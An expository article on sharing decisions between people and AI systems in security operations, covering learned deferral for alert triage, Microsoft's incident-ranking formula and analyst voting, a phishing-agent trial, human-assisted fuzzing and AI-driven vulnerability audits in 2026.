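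When Claude stopped on its own, it did so to offer the user a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to gather diagnostic information or test results in 21%, and to clarify a vague request in 13%. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions). Offering a choice between approaches comes close to co-direction, because the person picks the method before the agent uses it. But the agent writes the list of options and may leave out the best one.

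These data come mostly from coding, and Claude itself sorted the reasons into categories. Software is unusually easy to supervise because people can run it and see whether it works. Anthropic warns that the shift away from approving each action may be slower, or take another form, where checking an output requires the same expertise as producing it. Checking a security investigation often requires that expertise.

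### Learned deferral

Instead of stopping at a particular decision, a machine can pass a whole case to a person. In learned deferral, a model learns from past decisions which cases to pass on. Charusaie and Samadi (2024), in *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems*, write the loss on a case *x* as

*loss = r(x) × human loss + (1 − r(x)) × machine loss*

where *r(x)* is 1 if the person decides the case and 0 if the machine does. With unlimited staff, the machine should defer whenever its expected loss is greater than the person's.

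Staff are limited, so the size of the difference matters. Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, prove that if one of two decision-makers can take only a fixed share of cases, that share should be the cases where it has the largest advantage. For a SOC, this means ranking cases by

*expected machine loss − expected human loss*

and sending people as many from the top as they can handle. The ranking determines who decides a case. The order in which analysts work through their queue is another matter.

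Analysts help most where their error rate is furthest below the machine's, which may not be where the machine is least confident. Suppose the machine is wrong on 40% of one type of alert and analysts are wrong on 35%. On another type, the machine is wrong on 20% and analysts on 2%. If all errors are equally harmful, analysts' time is better spent on the second type, where they lower the error rate by 18 percentage points instead of 5, even though the machine is right more often on that type.

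Suppose a person would do better than the machine on 400 cases a day, and each case takes 6 minutes. Handling them all would take 40 analyst-hours a day. A team with only 24 analyst-hours a day can handle 240. The machine should refer the 240 cases where a person would improve most on its decision, and decide the other 160 itself, even though a person would do better on those too. If it refers all 400, the backlog grows by 160 cases a day. After five days, 800 cases are waiting, which is more than three days' work for the team.

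When cases take different amounts of time, the team should rank them by the gap per minute of analyst time. Each analyst also needs a workload limit. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) points out that, without limits, the best assignment could send every case to one outstanding expert.

### A version for alert triage

*Adaptive alert prioritisation in security operations centres via learning to defer* (Jalalvand, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) presents L2DHF, a deferral system that learns from SOC analysts' feedback. A group of classifiers first gives each alert one of five priorities, from normal to critical. If an analyst has already reviewed an identical alert, the system reuses the analyst's decision. For the remaining alerts, a second model either accepts the classifiers' priority or sends the alert to an analyst.

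The analyst's answer trains the second model. The model is rewarded for referring an alert with the wrong priority, with the largest reward when the alert was actually critical, and penalized for referring an alert whose priority was already right. It receives neither a reward nor a penalty for accepting a priority, so it isn't directly penalized for accepting a wrong one.

The simulation covered 12 weeks of work at about 400 alerts an hour, using two public datasets. On the first dataset, the full system gave the right priority to 97.7% of the critical alerts it processed, compared with 84.1% for the classifiers alone and 86.4% for a simpler system that deferred when the classifiers disagreed. Referrals fell from about 16 an hour at the start to 10 at the end.

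On the second dataset, the reported 100% accuracy for critical alerts covers only the 63% of them that the deferral model had time to process. The rest kept the classifiers' priorities, which were right 62.4% of the time. Across both groups, about 86% of critical alerts got the right priority, which is still a large improvement on the classifiers alone.

The study used the datasets' labels instead of decisions by real analysts, so its simulated analyst was always right. Ndichu and colleagues put the study in the lowest of their three tiers of evidence. The simulation did limit the analyst's time, assuming that an analyst spends 80% of each hour on alerts. Under that assumption, a team whose shifts total 24 hours could handle 192 six-minute referrals, rather than the 240 it could handle if it spent all of that time on alerts.

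Real feedback would also be less complete. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) notes that learned deferral normally needs a human decision on every training case, but fraud analysts, for example, mostly see the cases their model was unsure about. A SOC's records have a similar gap if analysts rarely examine the alerts the machine closes.

### Busy and tired reviewers

A fixed daily quota does not adjust to changes in workload. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) studies platforms that send a post for human review when its estimated harmfulness falls between two thresholds. With fixed thresholds, busy periods cause long delays, and in quiet periods reviewers have spare time while the machine makes mistakes they could have caught.

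Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, work out a rule for deferring to a person that takes the queue into account. The machine defers when the expected loss from its own error exceeds the combined loss from the review and the extra delay to other cases. The same alert might go to an analyst when the queue is short and stay with the machine during a backlog. In tests on question-answering datasets, taking the queue into account made no difference when experts could answer each question before the next arrived, but it became essential once questions piled up.

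The model assumes that cases arrive independently. An attacker could break that assumption by setting off hundreds of minor alerts, which would fill the analysts' queue and leave the alert that matters to the machine. A SOC that uses such a rule might therefore reserve some analyst time for its most important systems.

Saketos and colleagues also address missing feedback. When the machine handles a case without referring it, nobody finds out whether it was right. If it becomes overconfident about one kind of alert, it stops referring that kind and never receives the corrections that would reveal the mistake. Their algorithm avoids this by assuming the lowest plausible accuracy until enough reviews have come in. This leads to more referrals early on, when reviews can improve the machine most.

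People's accuracy changes too. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from about 83% at the start of the morning to about 72% shortly before noon. A system with one fixed estimate of human loss would send them too many cases late in the morning and too few early on. The paper's system adjusts its referrals based on whether the expert's recent answers were right. It was more accurate than standard deferral on three tasks, all with simulated experts. A SOC would have more trouble tracking recent accuracy because it may not learn for weeks whether a verdict was right.

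One person may also have to answer questions from several agents. Wang and colleagues show that scoring each agent's question separately can't give the best order, because answering one question delays the others. Their policy estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, it reduced costs by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three common rules for when to ask. The model assumes that people always answer correctly.

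Spending more on automation can also relieve reviewers. In the customer-service model from *Learning When to Automate* (2026), a more expensive chatbot attempt is more likely to resolve a request, so fewer requests reach human staff. A SOC could similarly run longer automated investigations when its analysts are overloaded, if the extra work settles more cases.

### Why deferral is not co-direction

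Deferral assigns each case to either the person or the machine. *AI, Meet Human* (2024), an overview of systems that combine human and machine decisions, gives a loss formula with one term for the machine's loss and one for the person's. For any case, one of the two terms is zero, and there is no term for a case that they work on together.

In the three-letter notation for organising, producing and selecting, a case is CCC if the machine keeps it, HHH if an analyst investigates it from scratch, and CCH if the analyst receives a finished report to approve. In all three, either the person or the machine fills each role alone. The machine also decides which cases the analyst sees, so it organises the workflow as a whole.

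Analysts have some influence on later cases because their answers train the deferral model. In L2DHF, a correction can change the priority of an identical alert and affect which similar alerts reach an analyst. It doesn't change the order of an agent's investigation, such as by having the agent examine the mailbox before the sign-in.

In the forwarding-rule incident, for example, if the agent was confident that the employee was travelling, a deferral system would probably have handled the case itself, and the analyst who had met the employee at the office that morning would never have seen it.

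A team could apply the same method to individual decisions within a case instead of whole cases. The agent would continue the investigation but refer the choice of scope to a person when its own choice had a sufficiently higher expected loss than the person's. This would be co-direction, because both would contribute to the same case. The team would need to know how often its agent and its analysts choose the wrong scope. It would have to collect these figures from its own cases, because the two datasets behind L2DHF contain labels for individual alerts but not for the scope of an investigation.

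## Deciding together what to investigate first

Cases sent to analysts join a queue, and on a busy day nobody reaches the end of it. *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale* (Freitas, Gharib and Magenheim, 2026) cites figures of up to 232 incidents a day at large organisations, 51% of which are never resolved. If analysts work from the top and the unresolved incidents are the ones they never reach, anything below about position 114 goes unread, and the next day's arrivals may push it further down.

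The order of the queue is therefore a judgement about what deserves attention, and a mistake in it is hard to correct because an incident that nobody opens produces no report for a reviewer to reject. A team can be right about every case it handles and still miss an attack at position 150. Ndichu and colleagues propose measuring this separately as the "uninvestigated rate", the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision.

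Display settings can hide low-ranked cases even from an analyst who scrolls through the whole queue. Microsoft's incident queue leaves out incidents of "informational" severity unless an analyst changes the filter. It also shows only recent incidents by default, though the documentation gives the period as one week in one place and six months in another.

Whoever sets the order holds part of the organising role, even if analysts make every verdict themselves.

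### Priority and verdict

An incident's priority is how soon someone should look at it, which is separate from the verdict on what happened. If antivirus software has already quarantined a well-known virus on a spare laptop, the incident is certainly malicious but can wait. An odd sign-in to a domain controller, the server that manages accounts for a whole network, may well be harmless but should be checked immediately.

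Confusing verdicts with priorities causes two problems. If every "harmless" verdict lowers the priority of similar incidents, a type of alert that is usually harmless but occasionally disastrous will fall to the bottom of the queue. And if people read a low priority as a verdict, they will assume that a case nobody has opened has already been cleared.

### How Microsoft's ranking works

Adaptive Incident Prioritization (AIP) orders the incident queue in Microsoft's Defender security platform for tens of thousands of customers. It does not determine whether an incident is a real attack. It adapts BM25, a formula that search engines use to rank documents by the words they contain, to rank incidents without a search query.

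AIP first turns each incident into labelled components. These describe the detection (such as the rule that raised the alert and its severity), the threat (such as the attack technique), or the possible impact (such as the involvement of a domain controller).

It then works out how much each component's repetition should count:

*frequency term = f × (k + 1) / (f + k × (1 − b + b × L / A))*

Here *f* is the number of times the component appears in the incident, *L* is the total number of components in the incident (counting repeats), and *A* is the average of *L* across past incidents. The setting *k* controls how soon repeats stop adding much, and *b* controls how strongly the formula discounts long incidents. Microsoft uses *k* = 2 and *b* = 0.5. In an incident of average length, a component that appears once gets 1, one that appears twice gets 1.5, and one that appears ten times gets 2.5.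 The value never exceeds 3, so a noisy rule that fires hundreds of times can't by itself make an incident rank first.

The next quantity is rarity:

*rarity = log((N + 1) / (n + 1))*

*N* is the number of incidents in the past 30 days across many organisations, and *n* is the number of those that contain the component. AIP recalculates these figures daily and ignores any component it has not yet counted, so a new detection rule adds nothing to a score until the next calculation.

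Rare things are not always urgent, so Microsoft's security researchers can adjust each component with a multiplier between 0.1 and 2. They mostly use it to reduce the weight of components they know to be uninformative. An incident's score is the sum over its different components:

*score = sum of (preference multiplier × expert multiplier × rarity × frequency term)*

The preference multiplier, which belongs to the customer, is 1 for now. A made-up incident of average length, with natural logarithms and *N* at one million, might score as follows:

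| Component | Past incidents containing it | Rarity | Times in this incident | Frequency term | Expert multiplier | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forwarding-rule detection | 1,000 | 6.9 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 10.4 |
| Medium severity | 400,000 | 0.9 | 3 | 1.8 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Technique label from a noisy custom rule | 100 | 9.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The total is 12.9. Without the expert multiplier, the noisy label would have contributed 9.2 points, almost as much as the forwarding rule.

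Because the score is a plain sum, AIP can explain it by listing the largest terms. An analyst would see the forwarding-rule detection listed as the main reason for this incident's position. The listed terms are part of the calculation itself, while many AI explanations are separate text that may not match the calculation they describe. The analyst still can't learn from the list whether the incident is urgent or what the detection tools failed to record.

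### How well the ranking matches expert judgement

To test the rankings, security researchers went through the full queues of 1,000 customer organisations and picked the incidents that analysts should see first, without knowing how AIP or any other method had ranked them. Freitas and colleagues then measured how much of each method's top ten was also in the security researchers' top ten.

| Method | Share of top ten that matched |
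|---|---|
| Random order | 9.5% |
| Arrival time | 13.7% |
| Number of alerts | 46.7% |
| Highest severity | 52.1% |
| BM25 alone | 78.6% |
| BM25 with expert multipliers | 90.3% |
| Full AIP | 92.8% |

Sorting by severity, as many teams do, gets barely half of the top ten right. The expert multipliers account for most of AIP's improvement over plain BM25. Security researchers produced both the multipliers and the reference rankings, so part of that improvement may reflect a shared professional view of what matters. The reviewers judged urgency from a fixed set of criteria, and the study did not track which incidents caused harm.

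Microsoft has also compared AIP with severity ordering using records of analysts' clicks. Across 473,000 daily queues, the ten incidents that AIP ranked highest drew 17.5% more views of alert details than the ten that would have ranked highest by severity. The two lists shared about 80% of their places.

These views are weak evidence of better outcomes. The screen listed incidents in AIP order, so AIP's top choices appeared where people click more. A view also shows only that someone opened an alert. An analyst might open a confusing but trivial incident five times and a clear-cut attack once. Freitas and colleagues describe the figures as evidence of engagement, not of productivity or incident value.

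Users kept AIP's default order in 97.4% of sessions. They may have agreed with it, but people also tend to leave defaults alone.

### Giving analysts a vote

AIP's preference multiplier lets analysts account for risks that their organisation may know about but a global formula leaves out. Analysts vote for a component to count for more or less in their organisation's queue. Each positive vote multiplies the component's weight by 2^(1/6), or about 1.12, and each negative vote divides it by the same amount. Six positive votes in a row double the weight and six negative votes halve it. These are the limits, as the multiplier can't go above 2 or below 0.5.

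Suppose an incident has components worth 4, 3 and 2 points, a total of 9, and trails another incident at 12. Analysts vote for the first component, which the leading incident doesn't contain:

| Positive votes | Multiplier | First component's points | Incident's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 4.0 | 9.0 |
| 2 | 1.26 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| 4 | 1.59 | 6.3 | 11.3 |
| 5 | 1.78 | 7.1 | 12.1 |
| 6 | 2.00 | 8.0 | 13.0 |

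The fifth vote puts it ahead. Votes after the sixth have no effect, so this incident could never overtake one at 14. If the component were worth 4 points in both incidents, the votes would raise both scores equally and the order would stay the same.

A vote applies to every current and future incident that contains the component, so an analyst who votes sets policy for the whole team. The formula also counts votes regardless of who cast them, so one person could cast all six unless the interface prevents it.

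Microsoft's researchers keep more control than a customer's analysts. If the researchers have cut a component to 0.1, the analysts can raise it to no more than 0.2, however many of them vote for it. This limit is sensible if the component is noise everywhere, but it causes a problem if one company needs that component.

The preference multiplier would let analysts help direct the queue, because their votes would change which incidents they and their colleagues see first. Freitas and colleagues report that Microsoft has tested the feature but not switched it on. Defender gives analysts a ranking with reasons, which they can re-sort or filter for themselves, but they can't change how the system ranks incidents. All 17 customers in a survey said the listed factors helped them understand the score, but only 10 gave an unqualified yes when asked whether the scores reflected priority. Six said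 "partially" and one said no. Some of those seven may have had local knowledge that they had no way to add.

### A randomised trial with phishing emails

Click records can't show whether a better queue helps analysts find more attacks. A randomised trial of Microsoft's phishing triage agent, an earlier version of the Security Alert Triage Agent, provides more direct evidence. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) assigned 167 professional security analysts to three groups. Each analyst judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. Pay depended on speed and accuracy.

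The 52 analysts in the control group saw the emails in random order. Another 59 first saw the emails that the agent had classified as malicious, but did not know that an agent had ordered them. The remaining 56 saw the emails in that same order, along with the agent's verdicts and explanations.

The headline result is that analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. This number needs some unpacking. All the participants worked through the entire queue. Bono then calculated how they would have done if the agent had closed the emails it judged harmless, as the product does, leaving analysts only the ones it had flagged. The result depends on how accurate the agent is and how many emails are malicious:

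| Share of emails that are malicious | Agent's precision and recall | Malicious emails found per minute, relative to control |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 100% | 6.5 times |
| 12% | 80% | 5.0 times |
| 20% | 100% | 4.0 times |
| 20% | 80% | 3.1 times |

Precision is the share of flagged emails that are actually malicious, and recall is the share of malicious emails that the agent flags. The agent made no mistakes on the 93 emails in the original sample, but its precision and recall were both about 80% in Microsoft's internal tests on much larger samples. The 5.0 figure is therefore a better guide than the 6.5 figure for a company where about 12% of reported emails are malicious.

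Bono compares the two groups that had the agent's order and attributes 83% of the largest gain to the queue, meaning the removal of emails the agent judged harmless, and 17% to the verdicts and explanations. Removing these emails has the same effect as putting them last if an analyst runs out of time after the flagged ones, but a new order alone saves no time for an analyst who finishes the queue. The 83% is an estimate of what a team gains by not reading most of its queue, and it depends on how well the agent judges what to leave out.

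The trial also found that verdict accuracy, measured by the F1 score (which combines precision and recall), improved by 77%, from 0.53 to 0.93. Much of this gain follows from the set-up, because analysts cannot raise false alarms if a perfect agent has removed every harmless email. With an agent that is right 80% of the time, the F1 score rose by 48%, but the share of malicious emails caught did not change significantly, so the gain came mainly from fewer false alarms.

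In each queue, Bono also planted one malicious email that the agent had supposedly judged harmless, with a plausible explanation. Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts missed it 46% of the time, compared with 17% for the control group. The planted email also came later in the queue for analysts with the agent, which may explain part of the difference.

Bono concludes that there is little point in showing analysts the emails an agent has cleared, since they will mostly agree with it. But analysts who worked without the agent caught 83% of these emails, so a second review can be very useful if the analyst doesn't see the agent's verdict first. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent, and the trial covered only one kind of alert, in which a single email contains most of the evidence.

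### Risk-based alerting

Many SOCs build their own rankings. In risk-based alerting, a team adds up the signs of trouble for each user or machine and investigates when the total passes a threshold. A crashing PDF reader, a new user account and heavy outbound traffic might each be too minor to examine, but all three on one computer within a day may indicate malware that is sending data out.

Teams that adopted risk-based alerting have reported large reductions in false alarms, but until recently nobody had evaluated the method systematically. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) turned it into a ranking and tested five possible signs of an attack on eight sets of alerts. The table gives each sign's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen real alert above a randomly chosen false one. A score of 0.5 is no better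 than guessing.

| Sign of higher risk | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Many different kinds of alert on one machine within an hour | 0.87 |
| Many alerts on one machine within a minute | 0.81 |
| High severity | 0.72 |
| Alerts that don't recur at regular intervals | 0.57 |
| Alerts of a rare type | 0.48 |
| Weighted combination of all five | 0.92 |

Uetz and colleagues chose the weights for each dataset using only the other seven, so the 0.92 reflects performance on unfamiliar data. In one dataset of 9,186 alerts, 44 came from an attack. A team that could read only the top 10% would have seen 43 of them with the combined ranking and about 29 when ranking by severity alone.

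AIP relies heavily on rarity, which gave Uetz and colleagues poor results, but the two measure it differently. AIP counts how many incidents contain a component across many organisations, while Uetz and colleagues counted how often an alert type appeared in one network within a day. An attack that sets off the same rule hundreds of times makes that alert common for the day. AIP also uses expert multipliers because rarity alone isn't enough.

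The best version of the method scores an alert using the alerts both before and after it, so it has to wait about 30 minutes with the one-hour window. When the researchers allowed it only earlier alerts, its average fell from 0.92 to 0.75, barely above the average for severity. Most of its advantage over severity therefore depends on the wait, which may be too long when an intruder is moving quickly.

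The study barely covers sharing the decision with people. Risk-based alerting normally lets a team raise the scores of its most important users and machines, but Uetz and colleagues left this out because such choices are subjective. They used attacks staged by researchers, and only one of the eight datasets contains normal activity from a real company. They have not yet tested the rankings with analysts.

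### How a shared ranking goes wrong

Analysts' votes can hide a whole class of attack. Suppose most forwarding-rule alerts at a company come from staff who send copies of their mail to a second account. Tired of checking them, the analysts cast six negative votes. An incident that used to score 13 points, 10 of them from the forwarding-rule alert, now scores 8. If the team usually gets through everything above 9, it stops seeing these incidents. When an intruder later forwards the company's invoices, nobody opens the incident, so nobody learns that the votes were a mistake or votes to raise the alert's score again.

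An attacker could encourage this by triggering harmless alerts of one type until analysts lose patience with them. Ndichu and colleagues warn of "suppression drift" and "attacker-controlled blind spots" in systems that use analysts' decisions to tune alerts.

Attackers can also adapt to a ranking that nobody has tampered with. They could try to evade risk-based alerting by spacing their steps so far apart that no two fall in the same time window. They could try to evade AIP by avoiding the components with the most weight or by making one of them common. If a component appears in 10,000 incidents out of a million instead of 1,000, its rarity falls from 6.9 to 4.6 and it loses a third of its weight. That would take about 9,000 extra incidents across many organisations, and Microsoft monitors for such sudden shifts. Avoiding detection isn't easy either, because a single step often triggers several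 rules at once.

Researchers have modelled this contest as a game. *Get Your Workload in Order* (2018) observes that intelligent adversaries change their behaviour in response to an auditing policy. The earliest such model, according to *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (2019), assumed that defenders investigate every higher-priority alert before any lower one. An attacker who knows that order, and roughly how far down the team gets, can choose an attack that triggers only alerts too low for the team to reach. A later model gave each type of alert its own budget, which stops one type from taking up all the analysts' time. *SAC-AP* (2022) looks for a mixed strategy, in which the defender picks among investigation policies at random, so that attackers cannot rely on any position in the queue to escape investigation.

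A more ordinary problem is that when a manager counts closed cases, analysts have a reason to vote for incidents they can close in five minutes over those that take an afternoon. They may do this in good faith, because a slow, inconclusive investigation can feel like a waste of time. Ndichu and colleagues list two related difficulties with learning from analysts' preferences: analysts disagree with each other, and a system can learn to score well on a substitute measure that doesn't reflect how well it detects attacks. Clicks and closure rates are both substitutes like this.

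### Random checks of low-ranked cases

The most direct remedy is to investigate some low-ranked incidents chosen at random. The team that leaves 118 of its 232 daily incidents unread could check five of those 118 each day. At six minutes each, this would take one analyst half an hour.

If a share *p* of the unread incidents deserved investigation, the chance that *m* checks find at least one is

*1 − (1 − p)^m*

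If *p* is 1%, 100 checks (20 days' worth) have a 63% chance of finding at least one, and 300 checks have a 95% chance. If 300 checks find nothing, the team can be fairly confident that it is overlooking less than 1% of these incidents, but 1% would still be more than one incident a day.

The checks also suggest that about 47 of the 2,360 incidents left unread over those 20 days deserved attention, since two of the 100 checks found one that did. The sample is small, so the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 166, but the team knew even less before the checks.

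Random checks are unlikely to catch a particular attack, since each unread incident has only about a 4% chance of being selected. They are better at revealing that the ranking is wrong about a whole type of incident, especially if the team picks some of the cases from types it has voted down. If forwarding-rule incidents make up 5% of the unread cases, five random checks will include at least one on only about 23% of days. Reserving one of the five for components with negative votes makes the team much more likely to notice when its votes have pushed a type of attack too far down the ranking.

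The person doing the check should reach their own verdict before seeing the incident's score or any agent's verdict, because analysts in the phishing trial often accepted wrong verdicts.

### Limits on preferences and a record of changes

AIP's bounds stop analysts from silencing a component, but they don't limit how far an incident can fall in the queue. Most incidents score in the low to middle range, so losing five points might move one down by three places or by eighty. Before saving a vote, analysts could therefore check which of last month's incidents it would have pushed below the point the team usually reaches. A team might also require votes from more than one person, let votes expire after a few months, and exempt some components from voting, such as those that indicate a domain controller.

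Microsoft's triage agent already has some of these safeguards for feedback on its verdicts. Before an analyst saves a correction, the agent shows the lesson it has drawn and checks for conflicts with earlier feedback. A feedback page records the original classification, the change, the analyst's explanation, the resulting lesson, who gave the feedback and when. According to Microsoft, only a security administrator can reject a lesson, so analysts can't remove bad ones themselves.

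A ranking needs the same kind of record, showing each component's weight before and after every vote. Microsoft keeps past versions of AIP's weights so that it can restore an earlier one. A customer with its own preferences would need the same ability. If a random check then found a real attack at position 180, the team could find the votes that put it there, ask the people who cast them why, and reverse them.

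## When the machine asks a person for help

Analysts who vote on a queue help decide what a system works on. A system can also make that decision itself and ask people only for input it lacks. Researchers who search for software flaws have measured how much such input can help.

### Why a fuzzer gets stuck

A fuzzer makes inputs by changing a sample at random. Better fuzzers keep any input that reaches a new part of the program and change it further. This takes them deeper into the program until they reach a condition that random changes almost never satisfy. For example, if a program continues only after a particular eight-letter command, there are about 209 billion combinations to try, which would take more than six years at 1,000 tries a second.

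Symbolic execution gets past many of these barriers by treating the input as an unknown, collecting the conditions that the program places on it, and solving them like a set of equations. But some conditions take too long to solve, and the method explores only small variations on paths the fuzzer has already found. In a game, for example, some code may run only when the player wins, which takes a series of sensible moves.

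### Small tasks for strangers

In 2017, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues built HaCRS, which added people to a fuzzer and symbolic execution. It extended an autonomous Cyber Grand Challenge system whose fuzzer started every search with the single word "fuzz". HaCRS sent small tasks to workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online market for such jobs. The workers, who needed no knowledge of computer science, tried to use a program in ways that reached code no earlier input had reached.

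The researchers illustrate the interface with a program that plays rock, paper, scissors. The worker sees a short description of the program, instructions, logs of earlier games, and a list of suggested inputs based partly on words that HaCRS found inside the program. The worker plays in a terminal window while a score shows how much new code they have reached. Bonus goals include making the program print a message that nobody has triggered yet. A worker who makes no progress can press an abort button or let the task time out, since the remaining code may be impossible to reach.

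The instructions avoided technical language, so workers read about "triggering functionality" instead of "triggering transitions". With the extra guidance, such as the suggestions and the list of untriggered messages, workers produced about twice as many useful inputs before running out of ideas when a program's purpose was easy to understand, and nearly three times as many when it wasn't.

Useful inputs went straight back to the fuzzer, which altered them to find crashes and reach more new code. HaCRS then converted what the fuzzer found into readable text where it could and showed it to workers as examples. Workers could also build on each other's inputs.

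### What produced the extra flaws

Shoshitaishvili and colleagues tested HaCRS on 85 small programs from the Cyber Grand Challenge, each with a text interface and at least one known flaw. The automated system found a flaw in 36 of them on its own and in 56 with human help.

| Set-up | Programs with a flaw found | Median share of code reached |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts alone | 0 | 47.2% |
| Fuzzer alone | 28 | 42.9% |
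| Fuzzer and symbolic execution | 36 | 44.9% |
| Fuzzer and people | 48 | 52.4% |
| Fuzzer, symbolic execution and people | 56 | 53.5% |

The non-experts reached slightly more code than the automated system but crashed nothing, probably because they used the programs much as the designers intended. For example, they typed valid equations into a calculator program. The fuzzer then added a symbol they had missed, and the program crashed. The fuzzer found no crash in an hour-long run that started from machine-made inputs.

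All 20 extra flaws were in programs whose purpose a person can reason about, such as games. Flaws were found in 51 of these 75 programs, up from 31. Among the other ten programs, some of which process data in ways with no obvious everyday meaning, the count stayed at five. Ten programs are too few to rule out a benefit there.

One of the 75 programs took pizza orders, and the customer had to choose a crust, then cheese, then toppings. The workers reached 52% of its code, while the automated methods reached 19%. The workers contributed ordinary knowledge of how the world works, which the 2017 system lacked.

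The researchers paid just over 300 workers a total of about $2,000 across all the experiments. Five computer science students also took part and found one flaw without the fuzzer, so the gain didn't come only from non-experts. The programs were much smaller than most commercial software. The researchers also report only one result for each set-up, and because fuzzing is partly random, another run might give a somewhat different gain.

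HaCRS could rely on strangers because it could check their work. It ran every input and immediately detected whether the input reached new code, so a useless answer did no harm beyond the few cents it cost. A SOC can't check most answers this way. If an agent asks whether an employee is travelling, the agent can't tell from the reply alone whether it's true.

### Who ran the search

The workers shared the producing role, while software kept the organising and selecting roles. A worker's input could open a new area for the fuzzer to explore. But a worker who thought the pizza program was a waste of time could not move the effort to another program.

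In the Stagefright search, the analyst held both roles. The analyst fixed flaws between rounds because a fuzzer that keeps crashing a program at the same shallow flaw may never get past it. The search led to several patches and eventually a rewrite of the whole library.

An analyst can do this for one library at a time. HaCRS needed no expert to run each search, so it could spread cheap human help over dozens of programs. Its designers wanted that scale because experts are scarce, and scale is a good reason to have people only produce results when software can judge them.

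### What people did in the 2026 audits

AI models can now do the job that HaCRS gave to people. In June 2026, the security firm Trail of Bits gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber the narrow goal of finding remotely exploitable flaws, with no instructions on how to find them. According to *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026), the model set up a full fuzzing campaign in under a day and drew its starting inputs from the project's existing tests. The firm estimates that one of its experts would have needed two to three weeks. The title of Trail of Bits' *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026) indicates that the target was zlib, a compression library, which is the kind of software that Shoshitaishvili and colleagues expected to be hard for their human helpers.

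OpenAI automated still more of the work in its search of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. *A thousand fewer paths to root*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, describes a pipeline of agents that finds flaws, validates them, assesses whether an attacker could exploit them, and writes patches. One run did this for 948 flaws that would let someone with limited access to a machine take it over, at a cost of $1.2 million. *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the agents built a working exploit for each flaw. A working exploit is strong proof that a flaw is real, so the agents also did much of the selecting.

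People did more in the audits that led to PHP's emergency release of 21 October 2026. PHP is a programming language used by a large share of websites, and the release fixed two critical flaws that could let an outsider run code on a server. The security firm Calif found one of them through Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme that helps open-source projects find and repair flaws.

According to Calif's *php2shell*, people chose the target and where to look. Calif picked PHP because a flaw there would affect so many sites. Its researchers then asked questions based on a flaw their colleague Stefan Esser had found in 2004 in how PHP behaves when it reaches its memory limit. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the October post in OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* series. After the first discovery, they kept searching and found two variants that worked more reliably.

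People also confirmed the findings and decided how serious they were. OpenAI says in its June announcement of *Patch the Planet* that security engineers review findings before they reach maintainers, who look after a project's code. PHP's security team then checks each report again. In *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, Daubois (2026) says the team uses an OpenAI model to test claims, group reports with the same cause and suggest which to read first. A person still tries to reproduce every reported problem, sets its severity, and writes or reviews every patch.

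People spent more than two months coordinating the disclosure of the flaws. PHP's maintainers led the fixes while OpenAI, the security firm Wiz, Cloudflare and others prepared protections for websites. Two days before the planned release, the flaws' identifiers leaked online, and the PHP project published its fixes early. According to *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026), OpenAI has since drawn up a five-stage plan for future cases, under which maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first.

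In November, PHP patched seven more critical flaws, one of which came from an incomplete October fix (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

### Where the queue formed

AI tools have made security reports much easier to write, but people still have to read them. Between 1 July and 14 October 2026, PHP's security team published 15 vulnerabilities, closed 106 other reports as invalid, duplicate or impossible to reproduce, and still had a backlog. According to Daubois, ruling out a crash that can't be reproduced takes as long as confirming a real bug.

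The same thing happened on a larger scale in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's effort to find flaws in important software. In a May 2026 update, Anthropic said the bottleneck was people's capacity to triage and report flaws and to design and deploy patches. Five months into the project, the security company VulnCheck counted the entries in Anthropic's public ledger and found that only 9.8% of the findings had reached a maintainer and 0.8% had been fixed. The percentages imply a total of about 26,000 findings, of which 202 were fixed and 245 withdrawn. Some of the remaining 25,000 or so may be duplicates or false alarms rather than open flaws, and someone has to check them to find out.

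Slow decisions can also delay a fix, even when the queue is short. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) reports that a PHP developer had noticed the first signs of the memory problem in 2024. The team found several possible fixes, but each had drawbacks, such as breaking other people's extensions. Nobody had shown that an attacker could exploit the problem, and the team, which decided by consensus, could not agree on one of them. Work stalled and restarted for months. The Foundation calls this a structural failure, and the team is moving towards majority decisions.

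In August 2026, Calif supplied the missing proof, and the fix became the top priority. In this case, AI-assisted researchers gave people the evidence they needed to act, whereas HaCRS used people to help a machine overcome an obstacle.

### Whether human hints still help

Calif's experience suggests that they do. Its researchers expected to find nothing critical because other teams had already audited PHP extensively with AI. The PHP Foundation had also arranged a scan with Anthropic's Claude Mythos earlier in the year. But Calif got its first result within days of starting, after asking questions based on Esser's old discovery.

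OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem on 11 August, the same day as Calif, and Wiz reported further ways to attack it on 24 August. Unless they also started from Esser's work, the hint was not essential, though it may have saved time. Calif may also have had a stronger model than the earlier auditors. Calif's audit did not compare the same model on the same code with and without the hint, which would be necessary to separate these explanations.

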